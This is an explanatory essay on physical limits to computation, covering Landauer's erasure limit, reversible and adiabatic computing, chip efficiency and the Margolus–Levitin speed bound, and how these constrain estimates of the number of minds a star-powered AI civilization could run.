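# How physical limits on computation constrain long-run scenarios for AI-run civilizations

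## The quantities behind claims about computing civilizations

Physical laws limit how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. These limits follow from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and relativity, and they apply to computers of any size. Writers on the far future use them because many forecasts of a civilization run by artificial intelligence depend on one very large number, whether of minds, simulated histories, or operations before the stars burn out.

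A typical claim of this sort is that a single star could run more minds than have ever lived. Demographers have a rough figure for everyone who has ever lived. The Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation, estimates in PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion members of our species have been born since roughly 190,000 BCE. It calls the exercise "part science and part art", since no population data exist for more than 99% of that span. The star's side of the comparison is a calculation with five ingredients: the power available, the share of it spent on computing, the operations that each joule buys, the operations that a mind needs, and the time for which everything runs. Leaving time aside for a moment, the other four fit on one line:

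N = f × P × η / C

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how much machine thought a civilization's energy supply could support. The symbols mean the following.

- N is the number of minds running at the same time.
- P is the power available, in watts (joules per second).
- f is the share of that power, between 0 and 1, that goes to computing and not to growing food, moving things or building more machines.
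- η (the Greek letter eta) is the efficiency of the hardware in operations per joule. The usual operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, which makes the unit FLOP/J.
- C is the computing rate that one mind needs, in FLOP/s. Most writers set it at one brain-equivalent, the rate that they take to match a human brain. Published estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

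Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 W today, counting all fuels and electricity. Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP/J for current AI hardware in real use and 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain. If all the power humanity uses went to computing, N would be 2 × 10^13 × 10^12 / 10^16, or two billion brain-equivalents, about a quarter of the number of people alive. Data centres drew about 4.7 × 10^10 W in 2024. Sharma subtracts cooling and other overheads and assumes that between 5% and 30% of the remaining computing is of the kind AI uses. The resulting capacity is between 200,000 and a million brain-equivalents. These figures are upper limits on capacity, and Sharma does not suggest that today's data centres contain a million digital minds (minds run on computers, whether copied from brains or built from scratch).

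N counts the minds running at one time, whereas 117 billion is a total of lives spread over some 200,000 years. At fifty years each, those lives add up to about 6 × 10^12 years. Fifty is generous, since PRB puts life expectancy at birth at about ten years for most of human history. A million minds would take six million years to match that total, and a trillion minds would take six years. Estimates of the whole future therefore multiply by duration. *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, converts the power output of one star into operations per second, multiplies by the number of stars within reach and by the lifetime of a star, and divides by the operations in one emulated life of a hundred subjective years. The speed of the minds does not affect such a total, because a mind running at ten times human speed needs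 ten times the computing rate but gets through its hundred years in ten.

### Bits, entropy and heat

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, by convention 0 and 1. A machine represents it physically, for example by the presence or absence of an electric charge. An operation is a step that changes bits according to a rule, but papers differ greatly in the size of the step they count. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, counts setting a single two-state element as one operation, so one FLOP on 64-bit numbers is at least 64 operations. Combining η in bit operations from one paper with C in FLOP/s from another will therefore overstate N by a factor of at least 64. Based on Gurses's figures, the supercomputer El Capitan, which led the world rankings through 2025, uses about as much energy per FLOP as 25,000 transistor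 switchings, counting the energy used by the whole machine.

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Ten bits with unknown values could be in any of 1,024 arrangements, so their entropy is ten bits. The same measure applies to the molecules in a room, but the numbers are far larger. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never falls. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the same amount of heat adds more entropy to cold surroundings than to warm ones.

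Free energy is the part of an energy supply that can do work before it becomes heat at the surrounding temperature. The Earth radiates almost exactly as much energy to space as it receives from the Sun, but it uses up the free energy in sunlight, which drives the weather and the growth of living things. A computer also uses up free energy. A data centre that draws a gigawatt and stores none of it gives off a gigawatt of heat, whatever it computes.

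Conservation of energy accounts for that much, but it sets no lower limit on the gigawatt. The second law does set a minimum for one kind of step. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), the researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of a register that holds either a 0 or a 1 and is reset to 1 regardless. The register could be in two states before the reset but only one afterwards, so its entropy falls. Entropy must therefore rise somewhere else, and in practice the register releases heat. Physicists call this step bit erasure, which means resetting one bit of memory so that nobody can recover its earlier value. The least heat it can give off is the Landauer limit, which rises in proportion to the temperature at which the machine sheds the heat. Flipping a bit has no such minimum, because a second flip restores the original state. A planet-sized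 computer that erases bits therefore needs both a source of power and somewhere to send its waste heat, the thermal radiation that leaves a machine once it has used the energy.

### The Kardashev scale

Writers usually take P from a classification that the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. He wanted to know how strong a radio signal another civilization might send, and sorted civilizations by the power they command. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković 2016) quotes the original definitions. Type I was a civilization near the Earth's level at the time, Type II one that harnesses the output of its own star, and Type III one with energy on the scale of its galaxy. To reach Type II, a civilization would probably need a Dyson swarm, which consists of many separate structures that orbit a star and together capture much or all of its light.

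In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale into a continuous index, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is the power a civilization uses in watts. An increase of 1 in K means ten billion times as much power.

| Level | Power | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | about 2 × 10^13 W | 0.73 |
| Type I (a planet) | about 10^16 W | 1.0 |
| Type II (a star) | about 10^26 W | 2.0 |
| Type III (a galaxy) | about 10^37 W | 3.1 |

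These levels are conventions. Kardashev set Type I at only 4 × 10^12 W, and according to Gurses, the practice of defining it as the sunlight that falls on a planet dates from the 1990s. For Earth, that sunlight comes to 1.74 × 10^17 W, seventeen times the Type I figure in the table. Ćirković also warns against taking the values literally, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun. Authors define K in slightly different ways, so humanity's value ranges from 0.55 to 0.76 in the literature that *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews. The index is also easy to misread because it is logarithmic. Sharma remarks that humanity has come roughly three-quarters of the way to Type I, but present power use is a five-hundredth of the 10^16 W that Type I requires.

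In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. It described them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The commission has since authorized the plan, according to ABC 10 News' *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026). A Kardashev II civilization uses the full output of its star, which for the Sun is 3.8 × 10^26 W. To reach that level with a million satellites, each would have to use 3.8 × 10^20 W, about two thousand times the sunlight reaching the whole Earth.

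The Kardashev scale measures only P, the power a civilization uses. Two civilizations with the same rating can differ a millionfold in computing if one's hardware performs a million times more computation per joule. Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury argued for abandoning or heavily revising the scale for reasons like this. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) acknowledges that the scale is crude but says there is no obvious better replacement. The scale is adequate for supplying values of P in a longer formula.

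### Estimates to the nearest power of ten

Most numbers in this subject are order-of-magnitude estimates, meant only to have the right power of ten. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a typical estimate of 10^16 operations per second for a human-like mind. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron by 100 operations per synapse per second. The entry calls this method "handwavy" and expresses doubt that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse.

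Errors in such factors multiply. Suppose f, η and C could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If all three errors push N in the same direction, N is off by a factor of a thousand. If they are independent and partly cancel, the typical error is nearer fifty. Sharma puts the joint uncertainty of the brain-equivalent counts at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 30 to 100 either way. The largest contribution comes from C, whose value depends on which events in a brain one counts as operations.

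Estimates of even a well-measured quantity can differ by a factor of three. Sharma puts data centres' share of the world's energy at 0.24%, and Gurses puts it at 0.7%. Their data are a year apart, but most of the gap arises because Sharma divides data-centre electricity by total energy supply, while Gurses first converts the electricity back into the fuel burned to generate it. Errors within a single calculation are just as easy to make. Sharma's central estimate of present AI capacity is a million brain-equivalents in one passage and "tens of millions" in another. The larger figure matches what the formula gives when f, the data-centre share of energy, is 1%, about four times the share Sharma reports.

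This looseness matters less when the estimate is far from the figure it is compared with. With Sharma's central values, the estimate for a Sun-like star is about eleven orders of magnitude above 117 billion, so the claim about minds and stars would hold even if the arithmetic were off by a factor of a million. The claim depends much more on whether a brain-equivalent of computing amounts to a mind at all. The comparison using humanity's present power is much less secure, because the formula gave two billion brain-equivalents against eight billion people, and a tenfold change in C could reverse the order.

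One commenter on the Bostrom passage objected to attaching any figures to the far future, because they make it seem measured when people know very little about it. The objection has force when a result depends on guesses about what future minds will be like, but much less when it depends on the Sun's output.

### Three kinds of limit

Given that difference, we can sort bounds by what would have to happen for them to change. Some bounds are laws of physics. A star gives off only so much power, no signal travels faster than light, and the entropy of a closed system does not fall. Only a discovery that overturned present physics could change these bounds. For this purpose, Gurses counts the second law, quantum mechanics, general relativity with a positive cosmological constant, and the Standard Model of particle physics as present physics. Laws of this kind come with conditions, which people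 often leave out when they repeat the number. For instance, the Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing as such.

Other bounds are limits of a given technology. Current machines range from 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP/J for El Capitan on high-precision arithmetic to a peak of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J for a 2024 Nvidia chip on very low-precision arithmetic. Neither value is a physical limit, and better engineering will raise both. Designs that exist only on paper also belong in this category, because they may obey the laws of physics and still be beyond anyone's ability to build.

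The remaining assumptions are about goals. Sharma calls f the policy variable and lets it range from 0.1% to 50%. Physics and engineering can't narrow this 500-fold range, because f depends on what the owners of the energy want. C also depends on goals, since a civilization might prefer a few enormous minds to many human-sized ones, or might not want to run minds at all.

Bostrom's estimate contains all three. Physics determines the output of a star. The swarm of collectors and the nanomechanical computers working close to the Landauer limit are technology, and Bostrom labels them as assumptions. The use of those computers to run human-like minds is a supposition about goals. Bostrom calls the result a lower bound because reversible computing (computing in steps that can be undone) or a colder universe could add orders of magnitude. The bound applies to what a mature civilization could do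 if the technology works, not to how many minds will ever exist, since f may be zero.

### Where the ideas come from

The astronomical side of the subject began in 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilization might surround its star and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) and, as the astronomer Wright (2020) recounts, soon had to explain that he meant a loose swarm of objects, not a solid shell. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, asked how much heat a computation must give off. Soon afterwards Hans Bremermann asked how fast a given mass can process information, a question Seth Lloyd returned to in 2000. In the late 1990s Bradbury described "Matrioshka brains", nested Dyson swarms built for computing, while Sandberg studied the physics of computers as large as planets.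 Bostrom used the numbers in ethics to ask how much is at stake in humanity's survival. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) reports on a recent meeting of astronomers and computer scientists at MIT about machine intelligences that would draw their power from supermassive black holes.

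## The energy cost of erasing information, and how reversible computing avoids it

A box holding a single gas molecule can serve as a one-bit memory. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The walls let heat through, so the molecule stays at the temperature T of the surroundings. Suppose someone wants to reset the bit to 0 without knowing its current value.

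1. Pull out the partition. The molecule now wanders through the whole volume V. This takes no work, but nobody can tell any longer which side the molecule came from.
2. Push a piston slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle. The molecule keeps striking the piston, with an average pressure of kT/v when the available volume is v. This is the ordinary gas law for one molecule, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work is the integral of kT/v from V/2 to V, which equals kT ln 2.
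3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston. The right half is empty, so this takes no work either. The molecule is on the left and the bit is 0.

The molecule's average energy depends only on T, so it is the same at the end as at the start. The work must have left through the walls as heat.

A cleverer machine cannot release less heat on average. The reset halves the space in which the molecule could be, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The heat released, Q, must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. That rise is Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer limit. The same argument applies to a bit stored as the charge on a capacitor or the direction of a magnet.

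An observer can set the bit to 0 without producing heat by first checking where the molecule is, but this only postpones the energy use. If the molecule is on the left, the observer does nothing. If it is on the right, the observer slides it across between two pistons, which takes no net work because the volume never changes. The observer, known to physicists as Maxwell's demon, now has a record of where the molecule was. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that the measurement itself uses no energy, and that energy is needed when the demon clears its memory.

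The figure kT ln 2 also depends on the bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and erasing it can take as little as 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes a more exotic exception, in which a machine can erase bits without giving off heat by using up an ordered store of a conserved quantity other than energy, such as the spins of particles. Making such a store presumably takes work, unless one occurs naturally.

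| Temperature at which the machine sheds heat | Least heat per bit erased | Most erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (room temperature) | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 10 K | 9.6 × 10^-23 J | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 4.2 K (liquid helium) | 4.0 × 10^-23 J | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 2.7 K (cosmic microwave background) | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.9 × 10^22 |

### Laboratory tests

For half a century Landauer's limit rested on thought experiments like this one, because nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. Antoine Bérut and colleagues first tested it in 2012. They used optical tweezers, which hold small objects in focused laser light, to create two dips in energy with a barrier between them. A microscopic bead represented 0 when it was in one dip and 1 when it was in the other. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, pushed the bead towards the chosen side and raised the barrier again.

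No thermometer could have measured the heat from one bead. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that experimenters instead record the bead's path and use conservation of energy to calculate the heat from the forces along it. The average heat fell toward kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field, notes that work with optical tweezers did not achieve complete erasure because the experimenters lacked full control over the shape of the energy dips. A later experiment achieved complete erasure and reached the limit.

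Barros and colleagues, some of them from the same laboratory in Lyon, have since measured what speed adds to the bill. Their memory is a tiny springy beam in air at room temperature, which vibrates about 1,090 times a second. Electronics that react to the beam's position apply a voltage so that the tip behaves as if it had two resting places, a few nanometres apart. Erasures lasting about a hundred times the beam's relaxation time, which is roughly two milliseconds, reach the Landauer limit to within 1%. For somewhat faster ones the average work follows a simple rule:

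W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

Here τ is the duration of the erasure and B is a constant of the device, about four milliseconds for this beam. An erasure in 18 milliseconds uses about 1.3 times the energy limit, and one in 9 milliseconds uses about 1.6 times, since halving the time doubles the excess over the limit. B depends on how quickly the device settles, so a smaller, faster-settling memory could erase far faster with the same excess.

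The rule changes when the erasure takes less time than the beam needs to relax. Heat cannot leave quickly enough, so the memory warms up and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to about 1 kT. A simple ramp of the voltage then often leaves the tip on the wrong side. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find better voltage sequences, then ran them on the real device. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's sequence needed a quarter of the work of the simple ramp and almost never failed. The extra work needed for fast erasure therefore depends partly on the technique, although even their idealised best procedure requires excess work that grows as 1/τ.

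These memories were built to approach the limit, unlike ordinary computer memory. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company NTT tested a cell of DRAM, the main working memory of present computers. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, behind a transistor that acts as a gate. The team built a silicon cell in which they could count single electrons at 300 K. However slowly they erased it, the heat released stayed above the Landauer limit.

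A capacitor has only one resting level, set by the voltage on the wire that feeds it. A stored 0 or 1 is a charge that the closed gate holds away from that level. When the gate opens, the charge rushes back and its surplus energy becomes heat, however slowly the other steps are done. In one run, the two stored values lay 3.7 electrons either side of the resting level, for which the team's formula gives a loss of about 1.8 × 10^-20 J, six times the limit. Spacing the values further apart makes errors rarer, but the loss grows with the square of the distance. Shimizu and colleagues expect much of modern electronics to share this constraint because it also uses transistors and capacitors, though no law of physics requires memories to be built that way.

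### Why refrigeration does not lower the limit

As the table above shows, an erasure at 4.2 K takes about a seventieth as much energy as one at 300 K. But if the surroundings are at 300 K, a refrigerator must use additional energy to move the heat out of the cold machine.

The second law also sets a minimum for this work. An ideal refrigerator that takes heat Q from a machine at temperature T_cold and releases it at T_hot needs work equal to Q × (T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold. It releases Q plus this work, or Q × T_hot/T_cold, as heat to the surroundings. Erasing one bit produces a Q of at least k × T_cold × ln 2, so the heat released to the surroundings is at least k × T_hot × ln 2. This is the same as the minimum for erasing the bit at the temperature of the surroundings. Real refrigerators have additional losses.

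In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current, in a thin superconducting film of niobium at 4.2 K. The vortex can settle at either of two nearby spots in the film, so it could store a bit. They drove it back and forth with an alternating current and followed its motion with a magnetic sensor on a fine tip. In the best case, each cycle used only four times the Landauer limit for that temperature. Driving the vortex steadily back and forth does not erase a bit, so they used a simulation to estimate the energy needed for erasure, which came out within ten times the limit.

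Four times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K is 1.6 × 10^-22 J, well below the room-temperature limit. Removing that heat with an ideal refrigerator would release 1.1 × 10^-20 J at 300 K, which is four times the limit at that temperature. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, likewise points out that refrigeration offsets much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

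Superconducting circuits can keep some of their energy advantage even after the energy for cooling is counted. In a talk on superconducting electronics, Johnson (2026) compares a four-bit adder in a 5-nanometre silicon process, at 8 × 10^-15 J, with a superconducting one at 8 × 10^-20 J. The ratio is 100,000 without cooling and about 100 with it. An ideal refrigerator would have reduced the advantage only about 75-fold, so the real one is more than ten times worse than ideal. The superconducting adder still uses less energy overall because its circuits waste so little. It gets closer to the room-temperature limit but doesn't lower it. Lowering the limit takes colder surroundings, which is why some writers want to compute far from any star, or to wait for the universe to cool.

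### How far present chips are from the limit

NVIDIA publishes figures for a whole 100-megawatt site built around its 2026 system, Vera Rubin. The site's peak rate is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Dividing by the power gives peak efficiencies of 1.4 × 10^13 and 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Real workloads run below the peak, and Sharma's working figure of 10^12 FLOP/J allows for that.

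One FLOP in an ordinary chip takes many erasures, so the gap between the chip and the limit is smaller than the factor of 350 million between 10^12 FLOP per joule and 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule at 300 K. A circuit multiplies two numbers through a chain of logic gates, most of which discard information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. With random inputs, it loses about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

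Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or roughly 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. Control circuits and less efficient designs could raise the number to 3,000. A 16-bit multiplier needs about sixteen times as many transistors, since the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. If each transistor switching counts as one erasure, a plausible range is 10^2 to 10^4 erasures per FLOP.

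| Erasures per FLOP | Landauer limit at 300 K | Gap from 10^12 FLOP/J | Gap from 10^13 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/J | 3.5 million | 350,000 |
| 10^3 | 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/J | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| 10^4 | 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/J | 35,000 | 3,500 |

The low counts suit 4-bit arithmetic, and the high counts suit 16-bit or higher precision. The most sensible pairings are therefore at the top right and bottom left of the table, and they give a gap of somewhere between ten thousand and a million.

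Much of that gap comes from the wiring. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit FLOP takes around 1.5 × 10^-13 J, while sending a single bit across the chip takes 6 × 10^-13 J, two hundred million times the Landauer limit. The chip must charge and discharge the wires' capacitance with every signal, and capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in two decades. Reliability also requires energy. Thermal noise would constantly flip a bit held by a barrier of only kT ln 2, so a dependable transistor needs a barrier ten to a hundred times higher, and an ordinary chip dissipates that energy as heat each time the transistor switches.

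Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used these quantities to estimate how energy-efficient the present kind of chip could become. They gave each quantity a range, such as 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J per switching and 0.1 to 0.6 V for the supply voltage, and drew values from the ranges many times. Their central result is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, with a typical uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The 16-bit figure is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when they wrote, and about 180 times that of the Vera Rubin site.

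The efficiency of leading chips has been growing by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Another 180-fold gain would take about 15 years at that rate. The same overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, a slower rate at which the gain would take 20 years. Designers have little room left to save energy by using shorter numbers, according to the overview, since AI arithmetic has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

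At 16 bits and 10^3 erasures per FLOP, this ceiling is about 1,200 times below the Landauer limit. Anyone who estimates the number of future minds from machines working close to the Landauer limit is therefore assuming a different kind of hardware. Ho and colleagues make the same point about their own figure, which excludes reversible designs.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies when two or more possible states of a machine turn into one. If each state leads to a different next state, the machine can run backwards, and no entropy has to leave it. Every step in a reversible computer works this way.

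A NOT gate, which flips a bit, is reversible. An AND gate is not, but the reversible Toffoli gate can do its job. The Toffoli gate has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1. When c starts as 0, it ends up holding a AND b, and applying the gate again returns it to 0. Since designers can build any logic circuit from Toffoli gates and a supply of fixed bits, no computation strictly requires irreversible gates.

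Each intermediate result takes up a blank bit, so a long computation that never erased anything would fill its memory with leftovers. Erasing them at the end would take as much energy as erasing them along the way. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a procedure that clears them without the energy that erasure requires. The computer runs the computation, copies the answer, and then undoes the computation.

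For example, a machine might need to check whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1, using three blank working bits x, y and z.

- Compute: write a AND b into x, c AND d into y, and x AND y into z. The answer is now in z.
- Copy: flip a blank output bit if z is 1. This step is reversible, because the output bit was known to be 0.
- Undo: apply the three AND steps again in the opposite order. This returns z, y and x to 0, ready for the next job.

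The machine has taken seven steps, while an ordinary one takes three. It has used one blank bit to store the answer and has erased nothing. Sandberg and colleagues likewise describe the remaining thermodynamic cost as that of setting up the input and writing the output.

Longer computations can need a lot of memory, because the plain procedure keeps everything until the end. Bennett showed in 1989 how to reduce the memory needed by running for longer. The machine saves its state at intervals and clears old saved states early by recomputing back to them. For a computation of 1,024 equal stretches, the plain procedure saves 1,024 states and runs 2,047 stretches, about twice the original work. Bennett's most memory-efficient scheme saves only 11 states at once but runs 59,049 stretches, 58 times the original work. Other schemes fall between these two, and programmers can often do better by designing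 an algorithm that leaves little leftover data.

Undoing a computation saves energy only if the extra steps give off less heat than the erasures would have. On present chips they would give off far more, because most of the energy loss comes from charging wires and would be the same for reversible logic. Saving energy this way therefore requires different hardware as well as reversible logic.

### Heat falls as steps slow down

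An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply. If the wire has capacitance C and the supply has voltage V, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored on the wire, and half turns into heat in the resistance. When the chip later discharges the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too. Lowering the resistance does not reduce the heat, because the current gets larger.

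If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is CV/t. The heat in a resistance R is the current squared, times R, times t, or (RC/t) × CV². RC is the natural charging time of the wire. If t is a hundred times RC, the heat is 1% of CV², a fiftieth of the loss from abrupt charging. The circuit can then recover the stored energy by ramping the voltage down again. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Friction in moving machines behaves similarly, producing less heat per metre when the motion is slower.

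Heat per step is therefore proportional to 1/t. A chip at half speed gives off half the heat per step and takes half as many steps per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. FirstPrinciples reports how Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, applies this to AI: twice as many chips at half speed do the same work with half the power. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, AI suits this approach because its computations already run in parallel on many processors. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which reduces the time spent moving data.

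On conventional hardware, each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, so the rate of computing is proportional to power. Suppose instead that a civilization has M reversible devices, each giving off heat a/t per step of length t, where a is a constant of the device. Together they perform M/t steps per second and use power P = Ma/t². Eliminating t gives a rate of √(MP/a). Doubling the power then yields only 1.4 times as much computing, while quadrupling the number of devices doubles it without any extra power. The number of operations per joule, η, therefore depends on how much matter the civilization has to build with and how slowly it is willing to run the devices, rather than being a fixed property of the hardware.

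Slowing down a real device saves energy only up to a point. Transistors leak a little current even when idle, so each step also loses an amount of energy proportional to t. The total loss per step is lowest at some intermediate speed and rises if the device runs any slower. A civilization planning to use very slow machines would therefore need devices with very little leakage. Reducing leakage is an engineering problem, and there is no known physical minimum.

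### Reversible hardware so far

Moving a bit along a line of memory cells erases nothing, and superconducting circuits have done it using less than kT ln 2 of energy per step. The challenge is to perform useful logic at practical speeds. Michael Frank has worked on this since he was a student at MIT in the 1990s, and he later led research at Sandia National Laboratories. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, published in Sandia News, motivates the work by predicting that the efficiency gains behind faster supercomputers will soon slow. It also presents simulations of a simple circuit in "two-level adiabatic logic", Frank's circuit design style in which every voltage changes gradually.

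Frank has since joined Earley at Vaire. Their first chip, Ice River, uses an older 22-nanometre silicon process. A resonator on the chip swings its voltage up and down, passing energy to the logic circuits and recovering part of it. In August 2025 the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. The adder's factor fits the 30% saving, since 1/1.41 is about 0.71.

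A saving of 30% is only about what conventional chips achieve in one year at the rate Epoch AI reports, since a 40% rise in efficiency cuts the energy per operation by 29%. It shows that a complete system, including the resonator, can recover more energy than it uses for the recovery. Earlier work had often not counted the energy used by the power supply. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that most of the effort had gone into the resonator. The logic was deliberately limited to adders and shift registers, and the second chip would focus on the logic. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the early silicon as proof of concept.

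Ho and colleagues were sceptical of getting much further with standard silicon. Gradual switching requires signals to arrive in step across a whole circuit, which would mean reworking most of the chip. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that competes with an ordinary one, so the thousandfold savings that would matter for far-future estimates rest on the physics of slow switching and on small demonstrations.

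### The erasures that remain

Even a frictionless reversible computer sometimes has to erase information. New memory does not come blank, and zeroing N random bits takes at least N × kT ln 2 of energy. The same applies to overwriting old outputs. A computer that keeps recording outside events in a finite memory must eventually erase old records, because undoing a computation clears its intermediate results but not the records of those events.

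Errors are the other reason the machine has to erase information. Heat occasionally pushes a bit over its energy barrier and flips it, with a probability per attempt of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. An error-correcting code can find and repair the flipped bit, but the repair leaves behind information about where the error was, which the machine has to erase. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the machine can postpone the energy cost by moving this information into spare bits, though these need resetting before they can be reused.

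Erasing the records of errors in stored data can take very little energy. Suppose a bit has a billion chances a second to cross its energy barrier. With a barrier of 40 kT it flips about once every seven years, and with 60 kT about once every four billion years. A memory of 10^20 bits with the higher barrier would have around 900 flips a second. Recording the location of each flip takes about 66 bits, so erasing these records would give off less than 10^-15 W at 300 K. Errors during logic steps are likely to be more frequent, because a gate has to lower barriers to change a bit's state. Quantum tunnelling adds errors that cooling does not remove, though they are rarer in heavier bits.

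If b is the number of bits erased per operation, the Landauer limit allows at most 1/(b × kT ln 2) operations per joule. In an ordinary chip b is in the hundreds or thousands, but in a reversible machine it could be far below one. A brain-equivalent computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s and 300 K, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP, would need at least about 0.03 W. If it ran reversibly and overwrote a billion bits of memory a second, the minimum for the erasures would be 3 × 10^-12 W, ten billion times less. Switching would also produce heat, and with hardware anything like today's, it would produce far more than the erasures.

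## Limits on speed, memory and communication

Slow, reversible computing can in principle cut the heat per operation to almost zero. But even a machine that gave off no heat would face limits on how fast it can change state, how much information it can store, and how quickly signals can travel between its parts.

### Energy and speed

According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with mean energy E can switch between distinguishable states at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A quantum system whose energy is exactly fixed never changes in a way that a measurement could detect. To change detectably, a system must be in a superposition, a blend of states with different energies. Each part of the blend has a phase, which turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to that part's energy. Once the phases are far enough out of step, the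 system's new state is orthogonal to the old one, meaning that a measurement could tell the two apart with certainty.

A system with mean energy E changes fastest when it is an equal superposition of two states with energies 0 and 2E. The phase of the first state stays fixed while the phase of the second rotates 2E/h times per second. After half a turn, which takes a time of h/(4E), the two phases are opposite and the system has reached a state orthogonal to the one it started in.

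Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that no other blend with the same mean energy gets there sooner. They write the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t as a sum of one rotating term per energy level. To each term they apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards. Adding the terms gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

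where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A system can change state at most 6 × 10^33 times per second for each joule of energy it has above its lowest possible level. This limit applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can reach only half that rate. Dividing the energy among many processors leaves the maximum total rate unchanged.

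The quantum limit on speed concerns the energy a machine holds, while the Landauer limit concerns the energy it turns into heat. A bit that flips a billion times a second needs to hold only 1.7 × 10^-25 J, about 17,000 times less than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. The two are equal at around 17 trillion flips a second, so present chips are far from the quantum limit.

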